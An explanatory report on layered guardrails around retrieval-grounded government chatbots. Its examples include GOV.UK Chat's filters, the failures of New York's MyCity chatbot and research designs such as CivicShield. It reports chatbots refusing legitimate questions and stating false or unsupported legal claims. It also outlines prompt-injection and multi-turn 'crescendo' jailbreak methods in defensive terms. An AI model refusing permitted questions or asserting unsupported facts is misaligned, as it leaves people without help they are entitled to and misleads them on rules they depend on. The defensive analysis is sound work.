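# Layered guardrails around retrieval-grounded language models in public services

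## What is a grounded public-service chatbot, and what can go wrong with it?

A grounded public-service chatbot, run by or for a government, uses a language model to answer the public's questions from official documents. For example, a parent can ask about childcare in everyday words and get a short answer with links to the source pages, instead of a list of search results.

Britain's GOV.UK Chat opened without publicity to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Singapore was beta testing a chatbot in August, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). The United States launched America.gov in late September. Oberoi's *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it draws on more than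 29,000 official sources and will not handle forms or applications until 2027. Ukraine's Diia app has a beta assistant that already provides some services inside the chat, according to Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations*.

### How the model answers, and where retrieval comes in

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. To answer a question, the program computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Later rounds of training shape the output into helpful replies and make the model decline some requests.

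Nothing in that loop checks facts. Official letters contain codes of many lengths, and the model can write "an 8-digit code" as fluently as the correct number, with no sign of the error. This is usually called hallucination. *Evaluating chatbot architectures for public service delivery* (2025), from the University of the Aegean, attributes it to the model's reliance on likely word sequences, and cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which language models hallucinated at least 58% of the time on legal tasks. Models have become much more accurate since then, but they still work by prediction, and their training data still ends at some date.

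The standard remedy for both problems is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before anyone asks a question, the operator gathers a corpus, meaning the documents the service may use, and cuts it into passages. A separate embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. These lists go into an index. When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a list too, and the software looks for the passages with the closest lists. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows, which is near 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. Before the language model writes its answer, the software pastes the best few passages into the prompt (the text the model receives), together with the question and an instruction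 to answer from those passages.

The Government Digital Service (GDS), the team behind GOV.UK, built its first prototype this way. Its lead data scientist, Matthew Gregory, explained the design in replies to readers' questions under GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The system searched hundreds of thousands of GOV.UK pages, and the team worded the prompt so that the model relied "mainly" on the retrieved text and not on the knowledge in its weights. That instruction is just more text in the prompt, and nothing guarantees that the output will follow it. Searching by meaning can also return outdated text, because a passage on last year's childcare rules is about as close to the question as a passage on this year's.

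Groundedness is the degree to which the retrieved passages support the claims in an answer. A grounded answer can still be wrong if those passages are wrong.

Operators therefore add guardrails, which are any mechanisms outside the model that limit what reaches it or what reaches the user. A common type is the safety filter, which classifies text as allowed or not. An input filter checks the user's question, and an output filter checks the drafted answer. A layer is either a guardrail or the model's own trained tendency to refuse, and the stack is all the layers running together when someone uses the chatbot.

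Some layers exist because people attack these systems. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make the system produce output outside its intended use, for instance by framing a forbidden request as a scene in a play. In a prompt injection, the model wrongly treats a piece of text, often inside a document, as an instruction. This is possible because the operator's instructions, the question and the passages all reach the model as text, with no strict separation between instructions and data. *Evaluating chatbot architectures for public service delivery* points out that retrieval gives attackers more opportunities for prompt injection, because they can plant the text where a search is likely to fetch it.

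### One question, five ways to fail

The phone screens in the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) show the example question "How can I apply for free childcare?" The correct answer, from GOV.UK's page *Get free childcare if you're working*, is that a working parent in England sets up an online childcare account, receives an 11-digit code if the application succeeds, gives the code to a childcare provider and confirms the details every three months. The entitlement is 30 hours a week from the term after the child turns nine months, according to Lancashire County Council's *Apply for 30 hours childcare for working families*.

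Suppose retrieval fetches the right page, and the answer lists the steps correctly but adds that the code is valid for a year. No passage supports that addition, and a parent who believes it will miss the three-month confirmation. GDS saw a few invented claims like this in its first experiment, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Two layers address unsupported claims: the instruction to stay within the passages, and a check that compares the draft with them before the user sees it. If the passages hold no answer, the service should abstain, meaning it refuses for lack of evidence.

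An answer can also match its source and still be wrong, because the source is out of date or does not apply to the person asking. Childcare Choices' *Childcare entitlements FAQs*, an older official page, still lists 15 hours a week for children from nine months. A chatbot that retrieved it would give half the current entitlement, and the answer would pass a groundedness check. Even with a current page, the working-parent offer is for England, as Childcare Choices' *15 and 30 hours* makes clear, so a parent in Glasgow could get an accurate summary of a scheme that is not open to them. These errors have to be prevented before the answer is generated, by controlling which pages enter the corpus and who removes old ones, by improving retrieval, and sometimes by asking users where they live. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) warned departments that the chatbot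 can only be as good as the content they publish.

A childcare chatbot can produce harmful or improper content. A user might ask how to fake payslips that would pass the earnings test, or coax the system into writing abuse about nursery staff. Someone with no bad intent might ask whether the government's childcare policy is any good, and an official service should not take a partisan position. Input filters, output filters and the model's trained refusals address these risks. Across two pilots with more than 10,000 users, the Government Digital Service counted 508 jailbreak attempts and reported that its guardrails stopped all of them.

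Personal data is a more ordinary hazard. Parents have to give the childcare provider a National Insurance number and the child's date of birth along with the code, so it is natural to type them into the chatbot too. The details may then be stored in logs or passed to the company that supplies the model. A warning alone will not prevent this. One reader asked for help with a visa in the public comments on the Government Digital Service (GDS) blog post announcing the launch, and the published comment has blanks in place of the passport and application numbers. The chatbot can also reveal personal data if pages in the corpus contain details about named people. The layers that address these risks are a filter that detects and strips personal details from the question and, again, control of the corpus. GDS removed pages with personal data from its first prototype.

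Finally, the parent may get no answer. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how auditors typed "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" into the city's chatbot and received no informative answer. When they changed the ending to "5 year old kid", they received a detailed one. The auditors added that such sensitivity to wording may most affect people with learning disabilities or with English as a second language. A refusal of a legitimate question is called a false refusal. It helps to loosen a layer that is too strict, ask the user to clarify, hand the user to a member of staff, and monitor the chatbot so that somebody reads the questions that got no answer. Adding another filter will not fix the problem, because filters are one of its causes.

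### Why an official answer carries more weight

Government chatbots can fail in the same ways as those run by shops and airlines, but their mistakes do more damage, partly because people believe what a government tells them. In its first experiment, the Government Digital Service found that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because the chatbot carried the GOV.UK name. Jevin West of the University of Washington made the same point about New York's chatbot in *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024): "There's a different level of trust that's given to government."

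The user also can't switch to another provider, as an airline customer could, because no other office issues childcare codes. The deadlines are strict. For funding that starts on 1 September, a parent needs the code by 31 August, according to Surrey County Council's *Help with childcare costs*, and the next start date is 1 January. A parent who is one day late because of a chatbot's answer therefore loses a term of funded care, which is about 380 hours if a term is a third of the 38 funded weeks in a year.

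Pointing someone to the wrong scheme can be just as expensive. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, covers 85% of childcare costs, while the separate Tax-Free Childcare scheme covers 20%, according to CASE's *Childcare support could be substantially improved without substantial Government cost* (2026), research from the London School of Economics and a childcare coalition. On a monthly bill of £500, the difference is £325. The same researchers found that many lower-income working parents already go without support they could claim because the system is so complicated. A chatbot that explained the system well would help these parents, which is the best argument for building one. Wrongly telling them they don't qualify would probably harm them more than most people, since they are the least likely to have time to check.

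### New York's MyCity chatbot

The best-known failure of a public-service chatbot happened in New York. In autumn 2023, Mayor Eric Adams's administration released a chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its business web pages.

*Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, published by the nonprofit newsroom The Markup on 29 March 2024, reported the chatbot's answers to ordinary questions. The chatbot falsely answered that landlords need not accept tenants with housing vouchers, that restaurants may refuse cash, and that employers may take workers' tips. A housing lawyer who tried it got the answer that a landlord may lock out a tenant. Answers also varied between attempts. One reporter received the correct answer about vouchers,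 but ten staff members who then asked the same question all received the wrong one. The page advised users to verify answers through the links provided, but many answers had no links.

These errors look like several of the failures above, though tests from outside cannot show for sure which failure caused which error. Quartz noted that the correct rule on vouchers was on the city's own website, so either the corpus lacked that page, retrieval missed it, or the model's answer departed from it. Entrepreneur got a wrong answer about credit card surcharges, probably because the chatbot's information was out of date, as the relevant law had taken effect only that February. Offenhartz quoted a reply that a restaurant could still serve cheese with rat bites in it, which no plausible city document would support.

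Adams conceded that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, saying the city would fix the problems. Within days, the changes were mostly to the page's wording, which now called the chatbot a beta product and warned users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. These disclaimers did not change the underlying model. When reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, as quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

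The city later improved some of the chatbot's answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions it would accept. In March 2025 the city added content from 311, its general information line. By the time the Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, published the audit in December 2025, refusals had become a major problem. The responsible agency had listed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot had left 23 of them unanswered, including five about childcare. When asked about rubbish collection and cash assistance, it replied that it only knew about New York City government topics.

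The agency and the auditors also disagreed about how to measure accuracy and user satisfaction. The agency claimed accuracy above 95%, but the New York City Comptroller's staff recalculated it over all questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Of the 70 users who left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in July and August, 50 left a thumbs-down. The agency instead divided negative ratings by all responses, which gave about 2.25%. Neither figure measures satisfaction well, because the few users who leave ratings are self-selected and those who leave no rating may not be satisfied. The auditors recommended red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The agency rejected this and the other six recommendations, saying that it already did such testing, and supplied a one-page summary from 2023.

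Zohran Mamdani, the new mayor, was facing a budget gap in January 2026 when he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), and a notice on its page said that the beta test had ended. In a follow-up audit that City & State (2026) covered in August, the state comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools. In October the Mamdani administration proposed a rule that would require private companies to disclose automated customer service, offer customers a person to talk to and avoid incorrect answers, as Sundaram reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026).

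## What happens to a question on its way through the layers?

When a parent types "How can I apply for free childcare?" into GOV.UK Chat, the question goes through at least six steps. Some are fixed rules, ordinary code that treats the same text the same way every time. Others are calls to a language model, whose judgements can be wrong. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has described all of the steps in documents from different months of 2025 and 2026, but none gives the complete order.

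### Before the search

The question travels from the phone through a relay server to the Chat application, according to GDS's *Support GOV.UK Chat*. There, code searches it for personal data using regular expressions, which are fixed patterns of characters. The service's official transparency record, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, explains two of them. Text with an @ in the middle and no spaces counts as an email address, and 16 digits with no letters between them count as a payment card number. Phone numbers have a pattern as well. The code checks only the characters in the question, and a single match makes the application reject the question and tell the user.

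The childcare question matches nothing, so the application saves it in an encrypted database, and a separate process picks it up to answer it. This split dates from GDS's *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024). The team wanted the ordinary software to be simple and reliable early on, leaving "taming an LLM" (a large language model) as the main problem.

The jailbreak check comes next, or nearly next. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the application sends the question to a language model, which outputs a pass or a fail. A fail blocks the question. Matching patterns of characters would not work here, because jailbreaks have no fixed wording. But the checking model also has to process the hostile text, so a clever enough attempt may fool it. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), a blog post on jailbreaking, says that no language model is immune and that the team had already encountered the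 problem in its own testing.

The documentation describes this check as examining the user's question and does not mention earlier messages. That could matter because the chatbot uses previous messages as context for new ones (GDS, *About GOV.UK Chat*, 2025), and an attacker can spread a request over several messages, each harmless when read alone.

The router, which is also a language model, sorts questions by what the user wants. It works by tool calling, which means that the model outputs the name of one of several predefined actions and the surrounding software carries it out. The model may choose the wrong action, but it can only choose from the developers' list. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the engineering account of the service by the Government Digital Service (GDS), "Hi, how are you?" counts as a greeting. "Should I go back to work now that my baby is nine months old?" would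 probably count as a request for advice. The chatbot does not give advice, but it tries to offer such users another way forward. If a question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it. GDS added this feature after some users of its web pilot got no answer at all. "How can I apply for free childcare?" is a genuine question, so it goes on to the search.

The jailbreak check and the router both run before the answer is generated, but it is unclear from GDS's written accounts which runs first. If the router does, the model that decides what the service does next may receive hostile text that hasn't been checked for jailbreaks. It is also unclear whether the search waits for the router, though that would make sense because a greeting needs no documents.

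### From the search to the parent's phone

GDS uses Amazon's Titan as the embedding model for search. In October 2025 the index held about 700,000 passages from roughly 100,000 GOV.UK pages that GDS had selected. The software then reorders the results using weights that GDS staff set after reviewing every type of document on GOV.UK. These weights can move current guidance ahead of, for example, an old press release that uses the same words. Trained models measure similarity, but the ranking is arithmetic, and no model evaluates the question at this stage.

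The model that writes the answer receives the passages in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. Each passage comes with a description of its page and the headings above it, so a sentence such as "you must confirm every three months" arrives with the name of the scheme it belongs to. The model must also reply in JSON and cite the GOV.UK content it used. GDS says its changes to the prompt and format improved accuracy and stopped the model from inventing links. Where GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and points to the nearest guidance. The model can still follow the required format and attach a real link to a sentence that the linked page does not support.

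Before showing the parent the draft, the application sends it to a language model again, with a numbered set of rules against things such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. If the draft breaks no rules, the model returns "False" and "None". If it breaks rules 3 and 4, for example, the model returns "True" and "3, 4", and the code translates the numbers into the names of the rules. The verdict depends on the model's judgement, but the application always responds to it in the same way. It releases the answer if it passes and otherwise sends the parent a refusal message.

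GDS says the output filter checks the response against these rules, but does not mention giving it the retrieved passages. If the filter receives only the response, it can catch an insult or a party-political remark, but not the false claim that a childcare code is valid for a year, because that claim is polite, lawful and neutral. GDS does measure groundedness with LLM judges (language models that grade another model's text), but the transparency record lists this under evaluation, not among the checks on live answers. In the live service, protection against unsupported claims seems to come mainly from good retrieval, the instructions to the model, and the links given with each answer for the parent to check.

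Outsiders cannot read the rules because GDS kept the prompts and some of the configuration private when it published the application's code in January 2025 (GDS, *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*, 2025). Its jailbreak testing had shown that the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. They also contain inflammatory examples of how the system should not behave, which could embarrass the government. The secrecy is understandable, but it means that the public cannot check what counts as political rhetoric, and that the defence would be weaker if the prompts leaked.

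### A question with an email address in it

Suppose the parent instead writes, "My childcare account is under sam.lee@example.com and I never got the code. What should I do?" The pattern check matches the address, and the application rejects the whole question rather than deleting the address and answering the rest. The parent has to ask again without it. Because the application saves a question only after this check, the address should not enter the database, and no language model receives it. The user also cannot change the result by arguing, because the code matches characters without interpreting them.

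For the same reason, it is easy to get around by accident. "Sam.lee at example dot com" contains no @ and would pass the rule as GDS describes it. Names and descriptions of a family's circumstances have no fixed pattern. The check could also reject harmless questions. Childcare codes have 11 digits, like most British phone numbers, so a parent who pastes in a code might trigger the phone pattern, depending on how GDS wrote it.

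If the disguised address gets through, the application saves it and the language model processes it with the rest of the question. GDS expects that the output filter will "very likely" detect any personal data in the answer and withhold it. That would stop the chatbot from repeating the address, but the question would already be in the database. According to GDS's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, conversations stay on the servers for 12 months, even if the user clears the history on the phone. Anthropic, which makes the model, has no access to them because the model runs in cloud accounts that GDS controls.

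### One call, many calls or a specially trained model

GDS added the output filter in July 2024, after red teaming produced problem answers that the team did not think it could prevent by rewording the prompt. *Output guardrails* (2024), GDS's record of the decision, compares three ways to build the filter.

With a separate call for each rule, every rule has its own prompt and can have its own model. Staff can see which rule fired and change it without affecting the others. But if there were ten rules, the application would send the same draft ten times, pay for the text each time, and use ten of the calls that the supplier allows per minute. Running the calls in parallel would reduce the wait, but they would cost the same.

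A single call puts all the rules into one prompt. This is cheaper and faster, but it is harder to tell what led to a verdict, and GDS saw a risk that such a complex prompt would fail.

The remaining option was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples, in this case artificial questions and answers. GDS expected this to be accurate and well tailored to the service. But it would need a large training set, cost more to run and require retraining, presumably whenever the rules changed.

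GDS chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, partly because of the deadline for the public pilot. This approach had shown good accuracy in GDS's tests, and it used less text and took less time than separate calls or the team's early attempts at fine-tuning GPT-3.5. The decision record contains no accuracy figures, and GDS acknowledged there that without a fine-tuned model it would have no evidence-based comparison with one. The single call was therefore good enough for the pilot, but GDS had not shown that it was the most accurate option.

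The team also chose one general refusal message over a message that names the broken rule. This gives an attacker less information, though GDS did not list that as a reason. It also means that a parent whose legitimate question is refused has to guess what to change.

According to the record, the first version also did not account for the order or relative importance of the rules. The team planned to watch for false alarms, which would make the chatbot less useful, and considered missed violations "acceptable in a closed pilot". The chatbot has since opened to everyone with the app, so the filter now has to meet a higher standard than the one GDS used to choose it.

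By July 2025 the service was using Anthropic's Claude models to write its answers, according to GDS's *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025), but the documentation of April 2026 still describes one checker that tests a response against a set of rules. The checker's output includes rule numbers, which restore some of the transparency lost by using a single call. GDS also suggests that developers can paste the prompts into Anthropic's testing tool and ask the model for its reasoning, although the model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

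### Why the answer arrives all at once

In the pilots, users waited an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer. The Government Digital Service, which puts accuracy first, attributes the wait to the newest models being more powerful but slower. The layers must also add to the wait, because answering a genuine question takes a jailbreak verdict, a routing decision, an answer and an output check, each with its own model call. Some of the early calls could perhaps run at the same time, but the output check cannot start until there is a draft.

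Most consumer chatbots stream their answers, showing the text while the model is still writing it, to make the wait feel shorter. This conflicts with checking a finished answer before the user sees it. A draft might correctly list the steps for claiming free childcare, then end with a remark that the government has failed working mothers. The output filter would reject the whole draft before the parent saw it, but with streaming the parent would already have read the remark by the time the filter ran.

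As a compromise, the service could check one paragraph at a time and show each once it passes. A four-paragraph answer would then need four checks, and some violations only become visible in the whole text, for example when several neutral facts add up to a recommendation. Alternatively, the service could show the text immediately and remove it if the check fails, but by then people will have seen an official answer, and some will have taken a screenshot.

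The Government Digital Service invited 144 people to give feedback on four response speeds and three ways of presenting a response. Satisfaction rose when answers seemed to come faster, and streaming did well. The team is considering streaming but expects that redesigning some guardrails will take substantial work.

### The Carolina Guide

Other designers have arranged the layers differently. *Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about academic rules at the University of South Carolina. It must not recommend courses, speculate about whether a petition will succeed or reveal personal data. Five components, which the paper calls agents, run in a fixed order: an orchestrator classifies the question, a retriever finds passages, a drafting component writes the answer, a policy guardrail checks it, and a composer adds the sources.

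The system applies its restrictions at three stages. Before the search, the orchestrator refuses prohibited types of question with a ready-made message. During drafting, the prompt and a required output format constrain the model. The policy guardrail then checks the draft, automatically correcting minor violations and rejecting the draft only for major ones. GOV.UK Chat's documentation describes no such repair. Repairing a draft preserves useful answers, but it also means the student sees new text, and the paper does not describe a further check of that text.

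The Carolina Guide also handles sources more strictly. Code takes the citations from the university's document database, so the model cannot invent them, and a substantive answer must have at least one. If no passage reaches a minimum similarity to the question, the system refuses to answer and refers the student to a human adviser.

Its most unusual feature is that, after refusing a question, it can suggest one it is allowed to answer. A student might ask "Should I drop chemistry before the deadline?", which the system could refuse as a request for a recommendation. The orchestrator then picks out the important words and searches for related documents it is allowed to use. If it finds any, it shows a button that submits a permitted version of the question, perhaps "What is the deadline for dropping a course?" This adds about 150 milliseconds. A parent who got GOV.UK Chat's general refusal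 message would probably welcome the same help.

Torkian and Zhou built the suggestions but have not tested them with users, so nobody knows how often students click on them or whether they fit what the student wanted. They tested retrieval on 90 questions and the guardrails on 30. The system correctly refused 12 of 14 unsafe questions and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones. One of the two missed refusals was a request for speculation. The safety enforcement, which the paper calls deterministic, runs its steps in a fixed order, but a classifier at one of those steps can still misclassify. In the other missed refusal, the system retrieved rules from the university's Columbia campus for a question about its Aiken campus. A parent in Glasgow who receives England's childcare rules would face the same problem.

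The tests did not include prompt injection or attacks that run over several messages. They also used GPT-4o-mini, although the design specifies GPT-4 Turbo for writing answers. To test the citation requirement, two people reviewed 20 answers written with it and 20 written without it. They found unsupported claims in none of the answers with the requirement and in two of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

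The Carolina Guide took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond, about a quarter of GOV.UK Chat's wait. This difference is weak evidence of which service has faster layers, because the Carolina Guide searched only 264 passages from 16 documents and the two services use different models.

### CivicShield

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers designed for government chatbots, using ideas from fields such as aviation and immunology. Its main target is attacks that build up over a conversation. In a crescendo attack, for instance, the user starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates, often by referring back to the chatbot's replies. A filter that checks each message separately may miss the attack.

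| Layer | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Zero-trust foundation | Limits which data and services each session can reach, and verifies that the operator's instructions are authentic | Proposed |
| 2. Perimeter | Converts disguised text to a standard form, limits message length and frequency, and matches known attack phrases | Simulated |
| 3. Semantic firewall | Classifies the meaning of messages and keeps the conversation on permitted topics | Simulated |
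| 4. Conversation state machine | Keeps a running risk score and restricts the chatbot when it passes a threshold | Simulated |
| 5. Anomaly detection | Compares the conversation with known attacks and with normal use | Simulated |
| 6. Consensus | Has several different models generate or check an important answer | Proposed |
| 7. Human escalation | Involves staff according to the risk, up to taking over the conversation | Proposed |

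The design also keeps a trust level for each user, from 0 to 4. Each turn that looks harmless raises it by a small amount, α, and each turn that looks hostile lowers it by a larger amount, β. The drop is bigger when the signs of an attack are stronger. An attacker therefore cannot quickly regain the trust lost through one suspicious message.

The detector will sometimes mistake an ordinary message for a hostile one. If this happens on a share p of an honest user's turns, trust changes by an average of α(1 − p) − βp per turn, ignoring the adjustment for severity. Patil shows that this is positive only if p is below α/(α + β). So if trust falls ten times as fast as it rises, the detector must be wrong on fewer than one honest turn in eleven for trust to grow. Above that rate, honest users' trust drifts towards zero too. A harsher penalty for attackers therefore requires a more accurate detector.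 In the simulation, the mechanism worked as intended. Ordinary conversations ended with an average trust of 3.89, compared with 0.03 for crescendo attacks and 0.28 for attacks that drifted slowly off topic.

Patil ran only Layers 2 to 5, on 1,436 test scenarios that included standard collections of harmful requests, such as HarmBench, and of safe prompts that filters often mistake for harmful ones. The four layers together detected 72.9% of the attacks. They raised a false alarm on 13.8% of the harmless scenarios, or 2.9% counting only those the system blocked rather than just flagged. The simulated layers were probably simpler than the proposed ones, since the paper's comparison with other products marks two features of Layers 3 and 5 as designs only: behavioural anomaly detection and a method of tracking untrusted text through the system.

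The layers that nobody has tried would probably also be the most expensive for a public service. To save money, Patil would let routine questions, such as those about office hours, skip the consensus layer and require full agreement between models only for high-stakes ones. He counts legal guidance, eligibility for benefits and security-sensitive information as high-stakes. But people use a government chatbot largely to ask about taxes, benefits and visas. "Can I get free childcare?" is a question about eligibility, so several models would have to agree on the answer to a common question from parents. If the question touched on legal rights, a member of staff might also have to approve the answer before the parent saw it.

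## How far does restricting answers to official documents prevent errors?

A chatbot that answers only from official documents should not repeat rumours or advertising, and users can check its sources. But official pages go out of date, the search can fetch the wrong ones, and the model can add claims that none of them support. Operators try to deal with outdated pages when they choose the corpus, and with the other two problems by checking the search results and the draft answer.

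### Choosing the pages

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but GOV.UK Chat searches only about 100,000 of them. According to GDS's transparency record, the team left out the rest mainly to avoid personal data, but also because some content did not suit a chatbot. The software uses metadata, the labels that describe each page, to remove whole documents that are likely to contain personal details. Employment tribunal decisions, which name the people involved, would be an obvious candidate. This method is quick and predictable, but it loses anything useful in the excluded documents and can miss a name in an ordinary guidance page.

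*Message Queue consumption*, part of GDS's technical documentation, explains that the index takes its pages from the government's own publishing system, which sends out a message whenever an editor publishes or changes a page. The chatbot's software then checks that the page is in English, has a supported format and is not withdrawn. It deletes from the index any page that fails these checks, so a withdrawn page disappears without anyone on the chatbot team having to notice. If a page passes, the software splits it at its headings and replaces the passages that have changed. When an unexpected error occurs, however, the software discards the message and does not try again, because a developer will probably have to fix the code first. The index presumably keeps the old version until someone sends the page through again.

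Where the software splits a page also matters, because a badly placed split can separate a rule from its exception. In March 2025 GDS considered switching to a Google search product that could split pages automatically, but only by size. According to *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025), the team kept its own method, which splits pages by heading, partly because this lets the chatbot link to the right part of a page.

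Restricting answers to official documents does not prevent errors when an outdated official page is still online. Di Tunno and Starr (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, give an example from Britain's Department for Business and Trade. Google's AI summary gives the cost of setting up a charity as £40 by post or £13 online, but since February 2026 incorporating a company has cost £124 by post or £100 online. The department had updated its main page, but the AI found a neglected one that mentioned charities, according to Orlo's *How to make sure your AI search results are accurate*. An audit then found 150 pages with no current owner, fewer than 11 views and no updates in five years.

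Google's summaries draw on the whole web, but this error came from GOV.UK, so a chatbot restricted to GOV.UK could make it too. Pages like these used to do little harm because hardly anyone visited them, but software that searches by meaning finds them anyway.

GDS uses metadata to favour current and authoritative pages when it builds the index and ranks results. This probably does not help much when the system must choose between two guidance pages, since a label such as "guidance" does not show that a fee has changed. Someone in the department that owns the outdated page has to update it or take it down.

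### Rejecting questions that nothing matches

The usual search method returns the passages closest to the query, even if none is close. In a bug report for the wiki software XWiki, a developer complains that its search returns the requested number of passages "unconditionally, however far away they are". The irrelevant passages then go into both the prompt and the list of sources that the user sees.

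A similarity threshold is meant to prevent this. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two such thresholds for engineers who consult European railway specifications. The system usually retrieves three passages and averages their cosine similarity to the question. If the average is below 0.3, it rejects the question and shows a standard message. Otherwise, the model drafts an answer, and the system compares the draft with the same passages and rejects the draft if the average is below 0.5. The team chose both thresholds by testing.

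Averaging can make the system reject a question despite one strong match. If the three similarities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the first passage may well contain the answer, but the average is only about 0.27, so the question is rejected. Three mediocre passages at 0.35 each would pass. The Carolina Guide checks whether any single passage is close enough, which avoids rejecting questions with one strong match but lets a question through on one accidental match.

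In the first round of testing, five users put 108 questions to the railway system. They reported that the standard message sometimes appeared when it shouldn't, and gave 44% of the responses the lowest of four ratings. The team then added keyword search alongside the search by meaning and rewrote the prompt, after which the testers saw fewer problems with the standard message. By the third version, which used a new model and handled tables better, 15% of responses got the lowest rating.

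In the second round, the testers found more invented content when the retrieved passages had little or nothing to do with the question, which is the situation the threshold is meant to catch. The models were small, with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer, so a public service using a stronger model would probably see less invented content.

However, the underlying weakness does not depend on the model. Cosine similarity shows whether two texts are about the same subject, and a false statement can be about the same subject as the passage that refutes it. "Your childcare code is valid for a year" would score high against "You must confirm your details every three months". The second threshold can catch an answer about another topic, but it is unlikely to catch a wrong deadline.

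### Asking the model to ignore its training

According to GDS's record, GOV.UK Chat "specifically requests" that the language model ignore its previous training data. The operator cannot enforce this request by switching off what the model learned about childcare in an earlier year, because the model needs the same weights to read the passages and write grammatical English.

Removing a page from the index is a stricter limit, because the software cannot paste a passage it does not have, but it does not prevent every error. If the model's training data included the old childcare page with its 15 hours a week, an answer can still include "15 hours" after GDS has deleted the page.

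Models sometimes go beyond the text they are given. The main benchmark, RAGTruth, contains almost 18,000 answers from six models of 2023, in which people marked every stretch of text that the supplied passages did not support. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports that, in the benchmark's test set, 9.3% of GPT-4's answers contained unsupported content, as did 55.8% of those from Mistral-7B, a small open model. Today's models are better, so these rates are not forecasts for a service launched in 2026.

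### Grounded but wrong

Suppose somebody puts the earlier charity question to a chatbot that searches only GOV.UK. If the search fetches the neglected page, the draft might read "It costs £40 by post or £13 online." The passage supports both claims, so the answer is fully grounded, but both figures are out of date.

Suppose the search fetches the current fees page instead, and the draft gives £124 by post or £100 online. The answer is again fully grounded, and the figures are now current. But these are the fees for incorporating a company, and a charity doesn't have to be a company. A small charity can be a trust or an unincorporated association, neither of which pays an incorporation fee. If the search did not fetch the page that explains this, a user who asked about charities is told only what companies pay.

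Fetching both pages would help, but the right answer would still depend on which kind of charity the person has in mind, and they may not know there is a choice. The chatbot would have to ask or explain the options.

Official sources can also be wrong or disputed. America.gov promises "simple answers only from official government sources". Around the chatbot's launch, Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and some of the answers were wrong (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). The health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., so a model that accurately repeats the agencies' guidance will also repeat any mistakes in it.

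### How groundedness checkers work

A groundedness checker compares the answer with the passages. In *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model first splits each sentence of the answer into claims that make sense on their own. The model does not see the passages at this stage, so their wording cannot influence how it phrases the claims. It has to keep negations, amounts, dates and words such as "may", because "you may qualify" and "you qualify" need different evidence.

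The software then divides the passages into overlapping blocks of 25 sentences. A judge model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or absent in each block. It then checks the claim again against the whole text, since the evidence can be spread out. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that verified new users can extend a free trial by seven days. One sentence states who is eligible and a later one grants the extension, so neither supports the claim alone.

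Many checkers score an answer by dividing the number of supported claims by the total. Suppose a draft tells a parent to set up an online account, wait for an 11-digit code and give the code to the childcare provider, and adds that the code is valid for a year. The official documents support all but the last claim, so the score is 0.75. If the same false claim appeared alongside 19 supported claims, the score would be 0.95, but the parent would still miss the deadline. The score is useful for comparing two versions of a service but a poor basis for deciding whether to release a particular answer. Yu and colleagues reject an answer if even one claim fails.

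There are several ways to make the judgement itself. The simplest is to give an LLM judge the passages and the claim and ask whether one supports the other. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word:

P(support) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the result is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the claim passes the threshold of 0.5. An LLM judge needs no training examples, but its verdicts can vary a lot with the model and the prompt's wording.

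A classifier can be trained on answers in which people have marked the unsupported parts. LettuceDetect, for example, predicts which words of an answer lack support, and its larger version takes about 81 milliseconds. Training needs thousands of marked examples, and the classifier can still miss a fluently worded claim that isn't in the source.

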